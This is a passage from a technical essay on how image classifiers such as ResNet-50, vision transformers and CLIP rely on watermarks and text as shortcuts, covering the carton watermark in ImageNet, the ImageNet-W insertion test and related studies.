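More importantly, AUROC compares a class's output with and without the text, but doesn't compare it with the outputs for other classes. Suppose the "broom" output averages 0 on the original photographs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest output on a photograph is typically around 15. If text raises the "broom" output by 2.3 every time, its AUROC is about 0.95. But the "broom" output is still typically nearly 13 below the highest output, so hardly any predictions change.

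Text may also raise all the outputs together. A network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its outputs, so if text added 2.3 to all thousand outputs, each could have a high AUROC while every prediction and its confidence stayed the same.

The safe class may be sensitive to a watermark that has little effect on how pictures are classified. In this search, its output responded to Chinese text, but when other researchers switched off a network's filters for the watermark on pictures of safes, they found that the watermark wasn't decisive.

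An output can also have a low AUROC despite relying on a shortcut. Suppose a watermark strongly raises a network's "carton" score, but only in pictures of box-shaped objects. If these make up 2% of the photographs and the watermark doesn't affect the score on the rest, the AUROC is only about 0.51. A search over random photographs would miss this shortcut, although the watermark might make the network classify most crates as cartons.

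This search also used random text, whereas real marks repeat. Seven random Latin letters don't look much like the iStockphoto logo, so a network could respond to the logo but not to the letters. Adding real marks from the training photographs would be a better test for cases like Granny Smith, but that would require finding the marks first.

This sensitivity can also persist when developers adapt these networks to other tasks. They often keep all but the last layer of an ImageNet network and train a new last layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161, another of the twenty networks, on the 256 classes of a different collection, and some of the new outputs were sensitive to Chinese text. A search limited to ImageNet's own classes would not reveal these outputs.

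### Estimating how many were missed

Comparing two of these searches could give an estimate of how many marks they missed, which no single search can provide. Suppose one search finds watermark shortcuts in 20 classes, another finds them in 30, and 10 classes are on both lists. The first search found a third of the classes on the second list. If the searches are independent, it probably found about a third of all such classes, so the total would be around 60. Together they found 40, which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

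The searches would not be fully independent, because all of them would easily find a conspicuous watermark in the centre of the picture and have trouble finding a faint one on a few dozen photographs. This increases the overlap between their finds and makes the estimate too low. It would also be important to search the same network each time and confirm each find with an insertion test, since two searches may otherwise disagree only because the networks had learned different things.

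## Testing the carton class by adding a watermark to every image

Relevance maps are harder to read for cartons than for horses because the carton watermark usually lies on top of the box, while the horse tag was in a corner, away from the horse.

Li and colleagues made maps of marked carton photographs for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM. This method usually works from the network's last convolutional layer, where ResNet-50 has reduced a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell stands for 32 × 32 pixels, which is enough to take in a character and the cardboard behind it. The maps did highlight the area with the watermark, but the researchers concede that they are hard to interpret, and suggest that this may be why others had missed the shortcut. (One earlier study had in fact reported it.)

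Splitting the map, as Chormai and colleagues did, can separate the watermark from the box, but it doesn't show how many predictions depend on the watermark. To measure that, Li and colleagues ran an insertion test, adding the same watermark to all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They called the result ImageNet-W.

In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) explain that the marked and unmarked photographs differ only in the mark, so the mark must cause any difference in accuracy. The comparison of tagged and untagged horse photographs lacked this advantage.

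### How ImageNet-W is made

The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", 捷径, written three times in a row. It doesn't copy the wording of the carton watermarks, because networks respond to other Chinese text too.

Li and colleagues' code scales each photograph, crops it to the central 224 × 224 pixels, and then adds the watermark text. Cropping afterwards could cut off part of the text, so the code crops first. Every image in ImageNet-W therefore has the whole watermark, in the same place and at the same size.

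The characters are in a thin serif font, 36 pixels high. The text starts 1% of the way across the picture and 40% of the way down, and its six characters span about 216 of the picture's 224 pixels of width. This band covers about 15% of the picture, although the strokes fill only part of it. For networks that take larger pictures, the researchers enlarged the font so that each character was still about 16% of the picture's height.

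The text is white and half transparent, so where a stroke covers a pixel, the new brightness is

new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × 255

The watermark changes a dark pixel from 40 to about 148, which is easy to see, but leaves a white pixel at 255. It is therefore invisible on a pure white background, as in many catalogue pictures, so ImageNet-W may understate the mark's effect on such photographs.

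### What the measures capture

Li and colleagues use three main measures:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on ImageNet-W − accuracy on the unmarked photographs

Carton Gap = carton accuracy on ImageNet-W − carton accuracy on the unmarked photographs

change in carton probability = average probability of "carton" with the watermark − average without it

They compute the last one twice, over all photographs and over the 50 cartons alone.

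The IN-W Gap is usually negative, and a larger drop means that the watermark does more damage. The gap also includes damage that doesn't come from the carton shortcut. The text can hide part of the object, its strokes can resemble another object, or it can act as a shortcut for a class other than "carton". *DORA* (2022) gives some evidence of such shortcuts in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The researchers found internal units that respond to Chinese watermarks, then generated images that strongly activate those units. The network often classified these images as "carton", "apron", "swab", "monitor" or "broom".

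The Carton Gap is more specific, since hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. But it measures only recall. A network that called every photograph a carton would have 100% carton accuracy, and its Carton Gap would look like an improvement. The gap is also limited by the starting accuracy, because a network that already recognises 80% of cartons can gain at most 20 points.

The change in probability also registers shifts that are too small to change the prediction.

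### ResNet-50 with and without the watermark

The table gives the results for an ordinary ResNet-50.

| | Without watermark | With watermark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all classes | 76.1% | 49.4% | −26.7 points |
| Cartons recognised, out of 50 | 24 (48%) | 44 (88%) | +40 points |
| Average probability of "carton", all photographs | 0.07% | 7.63% | +7.56 points |

The network recognised 20 more cartons with the watermark than without it, while its accuracy over all classes fell by more than a third. General damage to the pictures can't explain both results. The watermark changed ResNet-50's prediction to "carton" for five cartons that the network had mistaken for a cradle, a paper towel, a printer, a wooden spoon and a modem. With the watermark, the network also labelled photographs of a goldfish, a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as "carton".

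The average probability of "carton" over all photographs rose to about a hundred times its original value. But this increase of 7.56 points is far smaller than the 26.7-point drop in accuracy, so most of the new errors probably involve other classes.

ResNet-50's accuracy on unmarked cartons was also low compared with its overall accuracy (48% against 76%). Li and colleagues attribute this to the validation cartons not having the watermark. Linhardt and colleagues report that 43.8% of the carton training photographs have the watermark and web address they studied, close to the 42 out of 100 that Chormai and colleagues found. A network that learned to use such a common mark would be at a disadvantage without it. But the class may be hard anyway, because cartons look like crates and packets.

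The Carton Gap could also arise because real cartons often have printing on them. A network might learn from that printing to treat any writing across an object as a sign of a box, in which case it would have learned partly from the object itself. An insertion test can't distinguish this from a learned response to watermarks. One way to find out would be to train the same network without the watermarked cartons and see whether the Carton Gap disappears.

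Linhardt and colleagues' own test used the real marks instead of an invented text. They had the ResNet-50 distributed with PyTorch, a programming library, choose between "carton" and one similar class at a time (crate, envelope or packet), using 100 test photographs for each pair. Pasting the watermark and a web address onto every photograph lowered accuracy for all three pairs. The researchers note that this isn't the worst case, because the marks were also on the cartons, where they should help. Marking only the other class would probably have lowered accuracy more.

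### Other networks trained on the same photographs

Li and colleagues tested many other networks. The table shows those trained only on ImageNet-1k. The networks whose names begin with "ViT" are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and pass information between all of them. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Change in carton probability, all photographs | Change in carton probability, cartons |
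|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.6 | +42.5 |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | 76.1 | −18.6 | +38 | +3.4 | +39.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.5 | −14.8 | +22 | +1.9 | +29.6 |
| ResNet-50 with Cutout | 77.0 | −18.0 | +32 | +2.9 | +38.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | −16.8 | +36 | +2.6 | +34.4 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.6 | −20.7 | +44 | +2.9 | +44.4 |
| RegNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 | +3.7 | +33.4 |
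| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 | +1.2 | +34.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | −6.7 | +26 | +0.7 | +31.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | +0.8 | +32.6 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 76.6 | −16.0 | +22 | +2.0 | +38.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 83.7 | −4.6 | +24 | +0.7 | +22.5 |
| ViT-L/16, MAE | 85.9 | −4.4 | +22 | +0.5 | +22.7 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | +0.4 | +29.6 |

With the watermark added, every network recognised at least 11 more of the 50 cartons. The IN-W Gap varies far more, with the largest drop over seven times the smallest.

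The three ordinary vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16) lost only 6 to 9 points of accuracy, much less than the convolutional networks. On photographs of cartons, the watermark raised their probability of "carton" by 31 to 34 points, about as much as it did for RegNet. But over all photographs, it raised their probability of "carton" by about 1 point, compared with 3.7 points for RegNet.

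A network can show this pattern even if it responds to the watermark on every photograph. Suppose the watermark always multiplies the odds of "carton" by 10. It then raises the probability of "carton" from 30% to 81% for a photograph of a box, but only from 0.001% to 0.01% for a photograph of a goldfish. A small average change therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the watermark, because the network may already be confident that most of the photographs show something else.

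The smaller loss of accuracy seems to depend at least as much on how a network is trained as on the transformer design. The ViT-B/16 trained with MoCo v3 lost 16.0 points, more than RegNet, although it has the same design as the ordinary ViT-B/16.

MoCo v3 is self-supervised, which means that a network learns its internal features from photographs without class labels. The developers then train only the last layer on the labels. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a Carton Gap of +44, so the unlabelled training must already have produced features that respond to the watermark, and the last layer only had to connect them to "carton". MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, is also self-supervised, but its developers then adjusted the whole network to the labels.

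### Differences too small to rank networks

Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and AugMix alter the training photographs to make a network more robust. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, Cutout blanks out a rectangle, and AugMix combines several distortions. None of these methods targets watermarks, and the four networks trained with them still had large Carton Gaps.

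CutMix had the smallest Carton Gap, 18 points below the ordinary ResNet-50's. That is a difference of nine photographs, and it should be read cautiously because the gap can vary between training runs of the same model. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) trained a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, three times on ImageNet-1k. Its Carton Gap was 28.7 ± 6.4 points, so repeating the training could change the result by several photographs. They report 28.7 ± 3.1 for DeiT-S, a similar transformer that also learned from another network's outputs. The IN-W Gaps, which are measured on all 50,000 photographs, varied less, at −10.0 ± 0.8 for ViT-S/16 and −8.25 ± 1.0 for DeiT-S.

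Li and colleagues' own results give a similar reason for caution. When they retrained only the last layer of the ordinary ResNet-50, with no measure against watermarks, its IN-W Gap hardly changed (from −26.6 to −25.4), but its Carton Gap fell from +40 to +30. Retraining the last layer with CutMix gave a Carton Gap of +32, no better than retraining without it. If CutMix does weaken the carton shortcut, it probably does so by changing the features in earlier layers.

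The published IN-W Gaps are also inconsistent. In a second set of results, Li and colleagues give −12.3 for Mixup, −19.5 for CutMix and −16.3 for Cutout, with the same Carton Gaps as before. CutMix has the largest loss of the three in this set but the smallest in the first, so we can't tell from the IN-W Gap which kind of augmentation helps most.

These uncertainties affect the ranking of the networks much more than they affect the basic finding. Every network in the table gained at least 11 cartons, which is more than the usual variation between training runs.

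### Other texts and scripts

To find out what it is about the watermark that matters, Li and colleagues tested the ordinary ResNet-50 with seven different texts.

| Text | Script | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut", three times (捷径捷径捷径) | Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "One two three four five six" (一二三四五六) | Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" (ショートカット) | Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut", twice (지름길지름길) | Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
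| "shortcut" | English | −6.4 | +8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | English | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" | Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

They conclude that the classifiers rely on the presence of a watermark rather than its content, because all seven texts lowered accuracy. But lower accuracy is weak evidence of a shortcut, because any lettering across the middle of a picture can cause errors unrelated to one. Most of the errors from the imitation iStockphoto watermark were of this kind.

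The Carton Gap is better evidence, and it depends heavily on the watermark's text. ResNet-50 recognised only two to four more cartons when the watermark was in English or Arabic, compared with 20 when it was the chosen Chinese phrase. If any watermark were enough to cause the effect, these numbers should be much closer.

The meaning of the text doesn't matter. Five of the texts say "shortcut", and their IN-W Gaps range from −2.7 to −26.6. Using Chinese text isn't enough either, since the gaps for the two Chinese texts differ by more than 20 points.

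Li and colleagues suggest that the other texts have less effect because their shapes are simpler. Stroke counts support this for the East Asian scripts. The chosen phrase has 57 strokes, the Korean text about 30, the Chinese numerals 19 and the Japanese text 16. The loss of accuracy and the Carton Gap both follow that order. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if ResNet-50 responds to dense, angular strokes like those in the carton watermarks.

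Complexity alone doesn't explain the English and Arabic results, however. The two English texts and the Arabic one reduced accuracy about as much as the Chinese numerals did, but they didn't make the network predict "carton" as often. Their Carton Gaps were +4 to +8, against +22 for the numerals. The most likely reason is that ResNet-50 associates "carton" with shapes typical of East Asian writing.

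The researchers' conclusion is therefore right in the narrow sense that the watermark doesn't have to name a particular carton factory. An unrelated phrase also works on ResNet-50 if it looks similar. But the shapes of the characters are part of the content too, and they have a large effect. Li and colleagues note that the reliance is stronger for text that resembles the training watermarks.

Bykov and colleagues found a similar dependence on script in their tests with random text. They placed the text at random positions, so the effect doesn't require a line of writing across the centre of the image.

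The seven-text comparison is limited because it covers only one network and the texts differ in width as well as shape. At the same font size, eight Latin letters take up less of the picture than six Chinese characters, so they also hide less of the object.

Li and colleagues chose the phrase in ImageNet-W partly because it produced the largest gaps, so the loss of 26.7 points is close to a worst case among the texts they tried. A different Chinese watermark may cause a much smaller loss.

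### Repeating the test on ImageNetV2

Li and colleagues also added their watermark to the photographs in ImageNetV2 to check whether the results depend on the particular photographs in the original validation set. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set for the same thousand classes, which other researchers collected by following ImageNet's procedure.

The overall losses were very similar. ResNet-50's accuracy started lower, at 63.2%, and fell by 26.1 points, compared with 26.7 on ImageNet-W. RegNet lost 16.6 points and ViT-B/16 lost 7.6. For every network trained only on ImageNet-1k and tested on both sets, the two IN-W Gaps are within about 2.5 points of each other.

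The carton results are much less precise because ImageNetV2 has only ten carton photographs, so each one changes the result by 10 points. ResNet-50's Carton Gap was +70, or seven photographs. Seven in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%, so this result alone doesn't show that the shortcut is stronger on these photographs than on the original 50. For ViT-B/32, ViT-L/16 and the largest MAE network, the gap was +30, or three photographs, which could easily be chance for a single network.

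These networks all had gaps of at least +30, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same ten cartons. A few photographs that are easily shifted towards "carton" would raise every network's score.

The change in carton probability is more useful here because it doesn't move in steps of 10 points. On the ten cartons, the watermark raised the probability by 53.5 points for ResNet-50 and by 21 to 44 points for the other networks trained on ImageNet-1k. These increases support the original finding, but ten photographs are too few to compare the networks.

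### Why stylised training pictures may strengthen the shortcut

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet has the largest Carton Gap on ImageNet-W, +52. Stylized ImageNet consists of the ImageNet training photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings. A stylised elephant still has the outline of an elephant, but its skin may consist of brush strokes. The dataset is meant to make networks rely on shape instead of texture.

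Writing survives stylisation because characters are recognisable by their shape. Li and colleagues examined stylised carton photographs and found that large watermarks were still legible, small ones kept their pattern, and faint ones on white backgrounds sometimes became easier to see. The stylisation replaced the brown surface of the cardboard, one of the real signs of a carton, but left the watermark in place, which would make the watermark a relatively better clue.

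Changing the background creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues cut objects out of their training photographs and placed them on new backgrounds, so that networks would rely on the object. The carton watermark lies on top of the box, so it moved to the new background too. ResNet-50's Carton Gap was +36 after they retrained its last layer with these pictures, compared with +30 after ordinary retraining. Retraining with stylised pictures also gave +36. Each difference amounts to only three photographs, so this is weak evidence that either method strengthens the shortcut.

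The network trained entirely on stylised pictures recognised 26 more cartons with the watermark than without it, a gain six photographs larger than the ordinary ResNet-50's. That difference exceeds the usual variation between runs, but part of it may reflect how many cartons each network recognised without the watermark. The ordinary network recognised 24 of the 50, so it could gain at most 26, or 52 points. The stylised network must have recognised no more than 24, since it gained 26. Its overall accuracy was only 60.1%, and if it recognised fewer cartons than the ordinary network without the watermark, it had more room to improve.

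The two networks also swapped order on ImageNetV2, where the stylised network's Carton Gap was +40, against +70 for the ordinary one, and its carton probability rose by 40 points instead of 54. ImageNetV2 has only ten cartons, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it makes the size of the effect doubtful. Training a network on stylised pictures after erasing the watermarks from the cartons would test the explanation directly. If the preserved writing is responsible, most of the 52-point gap should disappear.

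## Watermark reliance in models trained on larger web collections

ImageNet-1k has 1.28 million training images, while many newer image models were trained on hundreds of millions or billions. ImageNet's few hundred watermarked carton images would be a tiny part of such a collection, so one might expect models trained on it to rely less on the watermark.

A larger collection doesn't necessarily weaken a model's reliance on the watermark. The watermark is a useful clue because it is more common in pictures of cartons than in other pictures, and adding pictures from the same kinds of website can leave that ratio unchanged. Extra data helps if it contains watermarked pictures of many other things, or if it teaches the model to recognise objects so well that the watermark rarely matters. It didn't prevent the Granny Smith error in Noisy Student B7, which was also trained on 300 million private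 pictures.

### CLIP and its contemporaries

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers x, and another turns a text into a list t. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together, where

similarity = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a carton", and picking the class whose text is most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

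Most other large models do need some labelled photographs. In linear probing, developers leave the model unchanged and train only a new last layer on these photographs. In fine-tuning, they continue training all the layers.

Li and colleagues tested many of these models on ImageNet-W, their watermarked copy of the ImageNet validation set. The table shows results for CLIP and three other kinds of model, all from 2022 or earlier. SEER learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures, and BiT learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from ImageNet's makers. A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model, here CLIP. Developers fine-tuned SEER, the soups and BiT on ImageNet-1k.

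| Model | First trained on | Accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Change in carton probability, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | +1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7 | −4.9 | +12 | +13.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | +12.0 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 76.6 | −3.8 | +12 | +5.6 |
| Uniform soup, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 79.9 | −7.9 | +24 | +23.9 |
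| Greedy soup, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 81.0 | −6.5 | +16 | +23.9 |
| SEER, RegNet | Instagram | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 | +24.3 |
| BiT, ResNet-50v2 | ImageNet-21k | 82.3 | −8.6 | +28 | +29.7 |

These models lost 3.6 to 8.6 points of accuracy, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but each recognised at least six more of the 50 cartons with the watermark than without it. SEER's result is the easiest to interpret because Li and colleagues also tested a RegNet trained only on ImageNet-1k. That network lost 14.1 points and recognised 16 more cartons with the watermark, while SEER lost 6.5 points and recognised nine more.

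The watermark hardly ever makes CLIP classify another object as a carton. In the model trained on LAION-400M, the average probability of "carton" over all 50,000 photographs rose by only 0.03 percentage points, equivalent to about 15 more "carton" predictions made with full certainty. The 50 real cartons account for about seven of these. The model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points, or about 2,450 photographs, so nearly all of its new errors must have other causes.

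The evidence of a carton shortcut is weakest for OpenAI's CLIP. It gained six cartons, but its average probability of "carton" on these photographs rose by only 1.8 points, so it was probably already close to choosing "carton" for those six. It gained none of the ten cartons in ImageNetV2. The model trained on LAION-400M gained none there either, but its carton probability rose by 9.4 points. For the two models trained on LAION-2B, the probability rose by 10 and 19 points.

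### Probing and fine-tuning the same model

SWAG allows a more direct study of the effect of ImageNet's labels. Its developers trained networks to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then released a linearly probed version and a fine-tuned version of each. Each pair of numbers in this table lists the probed version first and the fine-tuned version second.

| SWAG network | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Change in carton probability, cartons | The same on ImageNetV2 |
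|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | −6.5, −4.5 | +22, +30 | +20.6, +26.0 | +17.6, +27.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | −7.7, −5.4 | +18, +24 | +19.7, +26.0 | +20.0, +32.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | −5.7, −3.2 | +6, +20 | +9.7, +19.1 | +12.5, +30.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | −4.9, −3.1 | +8, +18 | +12.8, +20.3 | +10.7, +21.5 |

The fine-tuned version lost less accuracy in every pair but had a larger gain on cartons. Anyone who looked only at the IN-W Gap would conclude that fine-tuning made the network less dependent on watermarks.

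The differences in Carton Gap are three to seven photographs, so any one of them could be due to chance. On ImageNetV2, the order reverses for ViT-L/16 by one photograph. But the watermark raised the carton probability more in the fine-tuned version in all eight comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because they share the same few cartons and training data, but together they make a real difference likely.

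The obvious explanation is that fine-tuning reintroduces the shortcut. More than 40% of ImageNet's carton training photographs have a watermark, and fine-tuning lets every layer adapt to them. Probing uses the same photographs and labels but can only draw on features the network already has. If Instagram contains few factory pictures of boxes, the network may not have developed a strong response to such watermarks before fine-tuning.

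Probing gives no protection when the earlier training has already produced those features, as in the case of the ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3.

The SWAG results have other possible explanations. The fine-tuned versions appear to have used larger images, up to 518 pixels wide instead of 224, which would make the characters sharper. The two versions may also have recognised different numbers of unmarked cartons, leaving one with more room to improve. Fine-tuning the same network at 224 pixels, once with the watermarked cartons and once without them, would separate these effects.

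The results for SWAG's fine-tuned transformers are also less encouraging about extra data. MAE networks of the same designs were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k before fine-tuning. The Carton Gap was +24 for both SWAG and MAE with ViT-B/16, +20 for SWAG and +22 for MAE with ViT-L/16, and +18 for SWAG and +30 for MAE with ViT-H/14. At the two smaller sizes, SWAG's 3.6 billion extra pictures made a difference of at most one carton image. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may undo much of the benefit of the larger collection.

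Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found in *From What to How* that classifying images by text with CLIP is more robust to accidental correlations in a dataset than training a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. The linear classifier can pick up whatever happens to go with each label in its training photographs, whereas a text such as "a photo of a carton" brings in only the associations CLIP already has.

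### Watermarked cartons in LAION

Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP's zero-shot Carton Gap could come from LAION, where they found watermarked carton pictures. They describe this as the first real example of a shortcut in a billion-scale training collection. The gap can't come from training on ImageNet's labels, because the zero-shot model wasn't trained on them.

The pictures show that watermarked cartons were available for CLIP to learn from, but not that the watermark predicts cartons in LAION, because Li and colleagues don't report how many pictures of cartons, or of other things, have it. Even if it does predict them, CLIP can connect the watermark with cartons only if enough of the watermarked pictures have captions that mention a carton or a cardboard box.

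The explanation is also less direct for OpenAI's CLIP, because it was trained on a private collection. However, LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to select pictures that matched their captions. If CLIP already associated the watermark with boxes, this would have given watermarked pictures of boxes a slightly better chance of entering LAION.

One comparison supports the explanation. The two ViT-L/14 models have the same design, but the watermark raised the carton probability by 13.8 points in the one trained on LAION-400M and by only 1.8 points in OpenAI's. This difference would be expected if the watermark and cartons were more strongly associated in LAION-400M than in OpenAI's training data, though the models may differ in other ways. An easy first check would be to count Chinese watermarks in a few hundred LAION pictures with "cardboard box" in the caption and in a few thousand others.

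### A logo on garbage trucks

Training on a larger collection can also make a shortcut easier to learn later. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found an example in ImageNet's garbage truck class, where some photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner. In earlier research, adding this logo to photographs made little difference to VGG16.

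Kauffmann and colleagues compared a supervised ResNet-50 with three trained without class labels. One was a version of CLIP. The other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained to match differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture.

The researchers first used BiLRP, an extension of LRP, to find which parts of two pictures make a model treat them as similar. BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Suppose one of these numbers is 2 for the first picture and 3 for the second, which adds 6 to the similarity. If LRP attributes 1.5 of the 2 and 2 of the 3 to the logo in each picture, the pair of logos receives 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 6.

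CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks with the logo relied on the logos, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. The insertion test that followed is more important, because maps can highlight text that a model doesn't use. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs.

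| Model | Accuracy without logo (%) | Accuracy with logo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |

CLIP fell from first place to second, behind the supervised network. It made 78 errors with the logo, 18 more than without it, and 43 of the 78 (55%) were photographs it mislabelled as "garbage truck". For the other models, that share was below 15%. When the researchers switched off the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, the classifier scored 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. The logo's effect therefore seems to depend on features that detect text.

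In this case, CLIP learned to detect the logo during its own training, and the link between the logo and garbage trucks came from ImageNet's labels. The supervised network learned from the same labels but hardly used the logo, probably because it had no comparably strong features for text.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such effects come less from the data than from the way a model learns. Text in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption, so CLIP's training encourages it to represent text prominently. SimCLR and Barlow Twins often train on crops that leave out the corner, so a logo there helps them little. This may also explain why MoCo v3, which learns from crops too, responded so strongly to the carton watermark, since a mark across the centre survives most crops.

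The argument is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet, so the models differ in both data and method. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), still names the method as a primary source of the problem.

The researchers also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images. Text annotations were a main reason it treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar. A classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy or otherwise ill patients from the more varied of its two sources. In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from their institute, BIFOLD, the researchers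 trace the reliance on text back to CLIP. That is likely, but they didn't erase the annotations to check how many of the ten errors the text caused.

### Reading a word or recognising a watermark

Insertion tests are harder to interpret when a model can read text in images. If someone writes "husky" across a photograph of a cat and the model answers "husky", it may have just read the word. It could make this mistake even if no husky photograph in its training data carried the word, whereas a class shortcut is learned from marks on training images of that class. The carton watermarks contain the names of factories and people, and the text in ImageNet-W means "shortcut", so a model can't arrive at "carton" by translating either one.

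In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested three models on photographs overlaid with the English name of a class. Their test set is also called ImageNet-W, but it has only ten classes, none of them cartons. Writing "husky" on the 50 cat photographs lowered accuracy by 42 points for CLIP and 16 points for SigLIP 2, a 2025 model also trained on pictures and text. Writing "church" on goldfish photographs lowered it by 24 and 12 points. The researchers selected pairs with large drops, so these are among the worst cases.

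Neither word affected DINOv2, which was trained only on images. The researchers suspect that it never learned to use written cues. But MoCo v3 was also trained only on images, and the carton watermark still affected it, so DINOv2 might respond to a mark that it can recognise without reading.

The SwordBench results also do not separate the effect of reading from that of a planted shortcut. The researchers trained a small classifier on each model's features, using photographs marked with the name of their class. The classifiers could therefore have learned that a certain pattern of letters goes with huskies, regardless of what the word means. Training them on unmarked photographs would show how much of the drop comes from reading.

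Logos can have a similar effect even when they don't name the class. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) searched a large bank of logos for ones that models trained on pictures and text associate with a chosen class. Some of the logos they found lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Because they searched for the most harmful logos, their results show that such associations exist but not how often they affect ordinary pictures.

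### Multimodal models

Researchers don't seem to have published Carton Gaps for the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, which answer questions about images. The newest ones published, from van der Wal and colleagues, are for small transformers trained on ImageNet-1k.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides broader evidence that multimodal models still relied on accidental correlations in mid-2025. It tested 15 models on 124 kinds of misleading correlation, and the best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The test is deliberately hard because its questions were developed from GPT-4o's errors. It doesn't measure reliance on watermarks, and the models are now more than a year old.

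The carton shortcut could be tested on a current model with 1,000 questions. One could ask the model to choose among five names for each of the 250 validation photographs of cartons, crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Repeating this three times, each with a different Chinese watermark, would help separate reading from the shortcut. The watermarks would be the phrase from ImageNet-W, a real factory name that doesn't mention boxes, and the word for "carton". If only the word for "carton" increased the number of "carton" answers, the model would probably be reading. If all three increased it by about the same amount, the model would be responding to the watermark itself.

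## How much accuracy the tags carry

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises 20 more of the 50 cartons on ImageNet-W than it does without the watermark. It didn't gain those 20 cartons on the ordinary benchmark, though, because none of the carton validation photographs has a watermark. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

1. The accuracy a tag earns on the benchmark. This is the model's score on the ordinary test photographs, minus the score it would have had if no photograph in training or testing had the tag.
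2. The accuracy the trained model loses when the tag is missing from photographs of the class.
3. The accuracy the trained model loses when the tag appears on photographs of other classes.

The amount a model gains from a watermark can differ a lot from the amount it loses when the watermark is removed. The cat and dog networks scored only 0.025 higher in AUROC with the 80/20 watermark than similar networks trained and tested without it, but they lost 0.06 when the watermark was removed. A network that learns to rely on a watermark may learn less about the animals.

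The number of tagged test photographs in the class limits both how much accuracy the tag can add there and how much the model can lose when the tag is removed. This limit doesn't apply to the accuracy lost on other classes when the tag is added to their photographs, because anyone can add it to all of them.

### The horse tag's share of the PASCAL VOC score

PASCAL VOC 2007 was split at random, so the horse tag appears in both the training and test images and can raise the Fisher vector classifier's benchmark score. Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted in a 2016 paper that the classifier would do considerably worse without the tag, but neither that paper nor their 2019 one reports average precision with the tags removed.

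Comparing horses with the other animals gives a rough upper estimate of how much accuracy the tags add. The classifier's AP averages 49.1 on birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep. If its horse AP fell from 80.45 to that level, a drop of 31.4 points, mAP would fall by 1.6 points, from 59.99 to 58.4, because horses are one of twenty classes.

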